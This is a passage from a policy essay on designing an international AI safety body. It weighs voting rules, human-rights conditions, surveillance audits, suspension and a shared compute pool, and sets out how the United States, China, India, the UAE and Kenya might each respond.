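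The voting rules would probably trouble China more than the reviews. Large AI companies would vote too, and the states together would have twice as many votes as the companies. States would receive votes according to how many of those companies they had, and each would have at least one. If half of the companies were American, they would cast a sixth of all votes and the US government nearly a third, giving the American side almost half the total. Kenya, which belongs to the G20 only through the African Union, might have no vote of its own.

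### Reserving the benefits

The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) applies its political condition to investment rather than membership. Its 1990 founding agreement directs investment to countries "committed to and applying the principles of multiparty democracy", but the Soviet Union was a founding member and China has been a shareholder since 2016. China can vote but receives no investment from the bank. A member whose policies conflict with the bank's purpose can lose access to its funds if two-thirds of the governors, with three-quarters of the voting power, agree. Russia and Belarus lost access in April 2022.

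The bank has applied its principle unevenly. It cut back lending to Uzbekistan in 2004, citing the government's failure to reform, and returned in 2017 after a change of president. But it kept investing in Egypt after the 2013 coup. A body that attaches the rights condition to benefits instead of entry can therefore still apply it selectively, although an Egyptian or Uzbek government knows that it won't lose its seat if it loses a loan.

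Competition between suppliers is another weakness. In 1992 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to sell reactors only to the five recognised nuclear powers and to countries that let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material. They exempted India in 2008, at Washington's urging. China later built more reactors in Pakistan, which had no exemption, and said an earlier agreement covered them. An American-led pool would face the same problem with chips if Huawei could supply the countries it refused.

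### A separate rights text

States that want a promise on rights can put it in a separate document instead of making it a condition of joining the safety body. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) works roughly this way. Countries outside the OECD can adhere to it without joining the organisation, and it recommends that everyone who develops or uses AI respect human rights and democratic values. It isn't legally binding. The OECD reports on how adherents carry it out, but the text sets no penalty for ignoring it.

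By December 2023 eight non-members of the OECD, including Brazil, Singapore and Egypt, had adhered to its Recommendation on AI (OECD (2024)). Saudi Arabia followed in June 2025 (Saudi Gazette, *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025)). In February 2026 it also joined GPAI, which now operates with the OECD. GPAI's founders cited their shared democratic values, but Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy that holds no national elections.

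Adherence is therefore very weak evidence that a government respects rights, though it gives critics a text to quote. A binding treaty, such as the Council of Europe's AI convention, would require more, but a government that relies on mass surveillance could decline to join.

### Limits on the body, and suspension

The drafters could also restrict what the body itself does. The IFC, the World Bank's arm for private-sector investment, has a list of businesses it won't finance, including weapons makers and tobacco companies. Its member states can still pay for weapons themselves. An AI body could refuse to supply surveillance equipment, certify it or write standards for it. No state would have to pass a test, so even China might accept such a rule. But staff would find it hard to judge general-purpose products, since a model that finds tumours in scans may need little adjustment to find faces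 in a crowd. A government that wanted a standard for its cameras could also seek one from the International Telecommunication Union instead.

Suspension at least responds to what a member does after it joins. The UN General Assembly can suspend a state from the Human Rights Council for "gross and systematic violations" by a two-thirds vote. It has suspended only Libya, in 2011, and Russia, in 2022, and Russia responded by leaving the Council. An AI body could define the grounds for suspension more narrowly, for example as refusing an audit that the state had agreed to.

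An AI body that suspends a state would also need to keep that state's duties in force, as the IAEA did when it continued to inspect reactors in South Africa. Similarly, when FATF suspended Russia in February 2023, it said that Russia still had to apply FATF's standards against money laundering. Nothing can stop a state from abandoning its duties in protest, however, so the AI body would have to decide whether punishing a member was worth the risk of no longer being able to monitor its data centres.

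### One design and five states

Suppose every member of an AI body has a vote, registers its large computing clusters, admits inspectors and reports serious incidents. The members also run a pool that provides time on advanced chips and access to frontier models. To use the pool, a state must accept the five-part surveillance limit drafted earlier and let auditors check its declared systems. The pool provides access over the cloud, so its operators can cut off a state that stops complying.

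This reverses the IEA's arrangement, in which associates get help but no vote.

| State | What it gains | What it would object to |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Inspectors in Chinese data centres | Inspectors in its own, and any pool open to China |
| China | A vote, incident warnings and inspections of American sites | Surveillance audits, and losing the pool if it refuses them |
| India | A vote and cheaper computing power | Audits of its police and intelligence agencies |
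| United Arab Emirates | A supply less dependent on American policy | Audits of its city-wide camera networks |
| Kenya | Computing power and models it can't afford | Rules written by others, and the cost of audits |

The United States would supply much of the pool and wouldn't need to draw on it. It would therefore lose nothing by failing the surveillance audit, even if its agencies kept buying personal data from brokers. The other members could require suppliers to pass the same audit before getting a vote on how to run the pool. But the United States might then withhold its chips and sell them directly to friendly countries.

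China would have to open its data centres in either case, and would want equal access to American ones in return. It would almost certainly refuse the surveillance limit, which would be a fair choice if the offer were genuine. But Americans who oppose selling chips to China worry about its military as well as its police, and a clean surveillance audit wouldn't reassure them. If Congress would block access even after a clean audit, the design should state a separate security condition. Otherwise it would repeat the 1974 trade bargain, in which Congress cut the reward it had offered Moscow.

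India would no longer have to argue about democracy scores, and it would have the vote it is still waiting for at the IEA. Its main difficulty would be the definition of a scan. India's national identity system, Aadhaar, handles more than a billion checks a month, most of which confirm that someone is who they claim to be. The draft limit would allow India about 140 million scans a year, which it would reach within five days if each check counted as a scan. An exemption like the one for passport gates would solve this, but face recognition in the streets would still count toward the limit.

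The Emirates can already buy American chips under the agreements announced in 2025, so the pool might not change their behaviour. In the earlier inequality, (p − q) × B > C, if Emirati officials think they have a 90 per cent chance of getting the chips without an audit (q) and a 100 per cent chance with one (p), the audit adds only 10 percentage points. That is unlikely to persuade a government that has covered Abu Dhabi and Dubai with cameras. The pool would work better if the United States stopped direct sales to states that failed the audit, but that would put its own Gulf deals at risk.

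Kenya has far fewer ways to get this technology. If its chance of affordable access were 20 per cent without the audit and 90 per cent with it, the pool would add 70 percentage points. Nairobi's police have a camera network that Huawei helped to build, and Kenya might well accept limits on it in return for computing power. Kenya would have less reason to accept them if WAICO offered similar help with no audit.

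### Whether the dispute comes back

Reserving the pool revives the original dispute. China could call the pool one of the "exclusive groups" that its 2023 initiative condemns, and Kenya could complain that the limit restrains states that need help while rich states can ignore it. The members would also have to choose the auditors, which would give them another chance to favour allies.

Failing the condition here matters much less than failing it at entry, though. If China fails a political criterion at entry, inspectors never see its data centres, but if it refuses the surveillance limit here, it loses cloud access that it might never have received, and the inspections continue. This works only if the pool leaves out whatever states need to carry out their safety duties. Adan and colleagues list testing software, testing standards and definitions of an incident among the things safety institutes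 can share at very low risk. Every member should get those, along with the verification hardware and warnings of accidents.

China might still refuse to join the safety body as a protest against the pool. The founders could reduce that risk by putting the pool in a separate treaty, so that a state could reject one and sign the other. The pool would then look a lot like Amodei's coalition, except that any state, democratic or autocratic, would have to pass an audit to enter and could enter if it passed.
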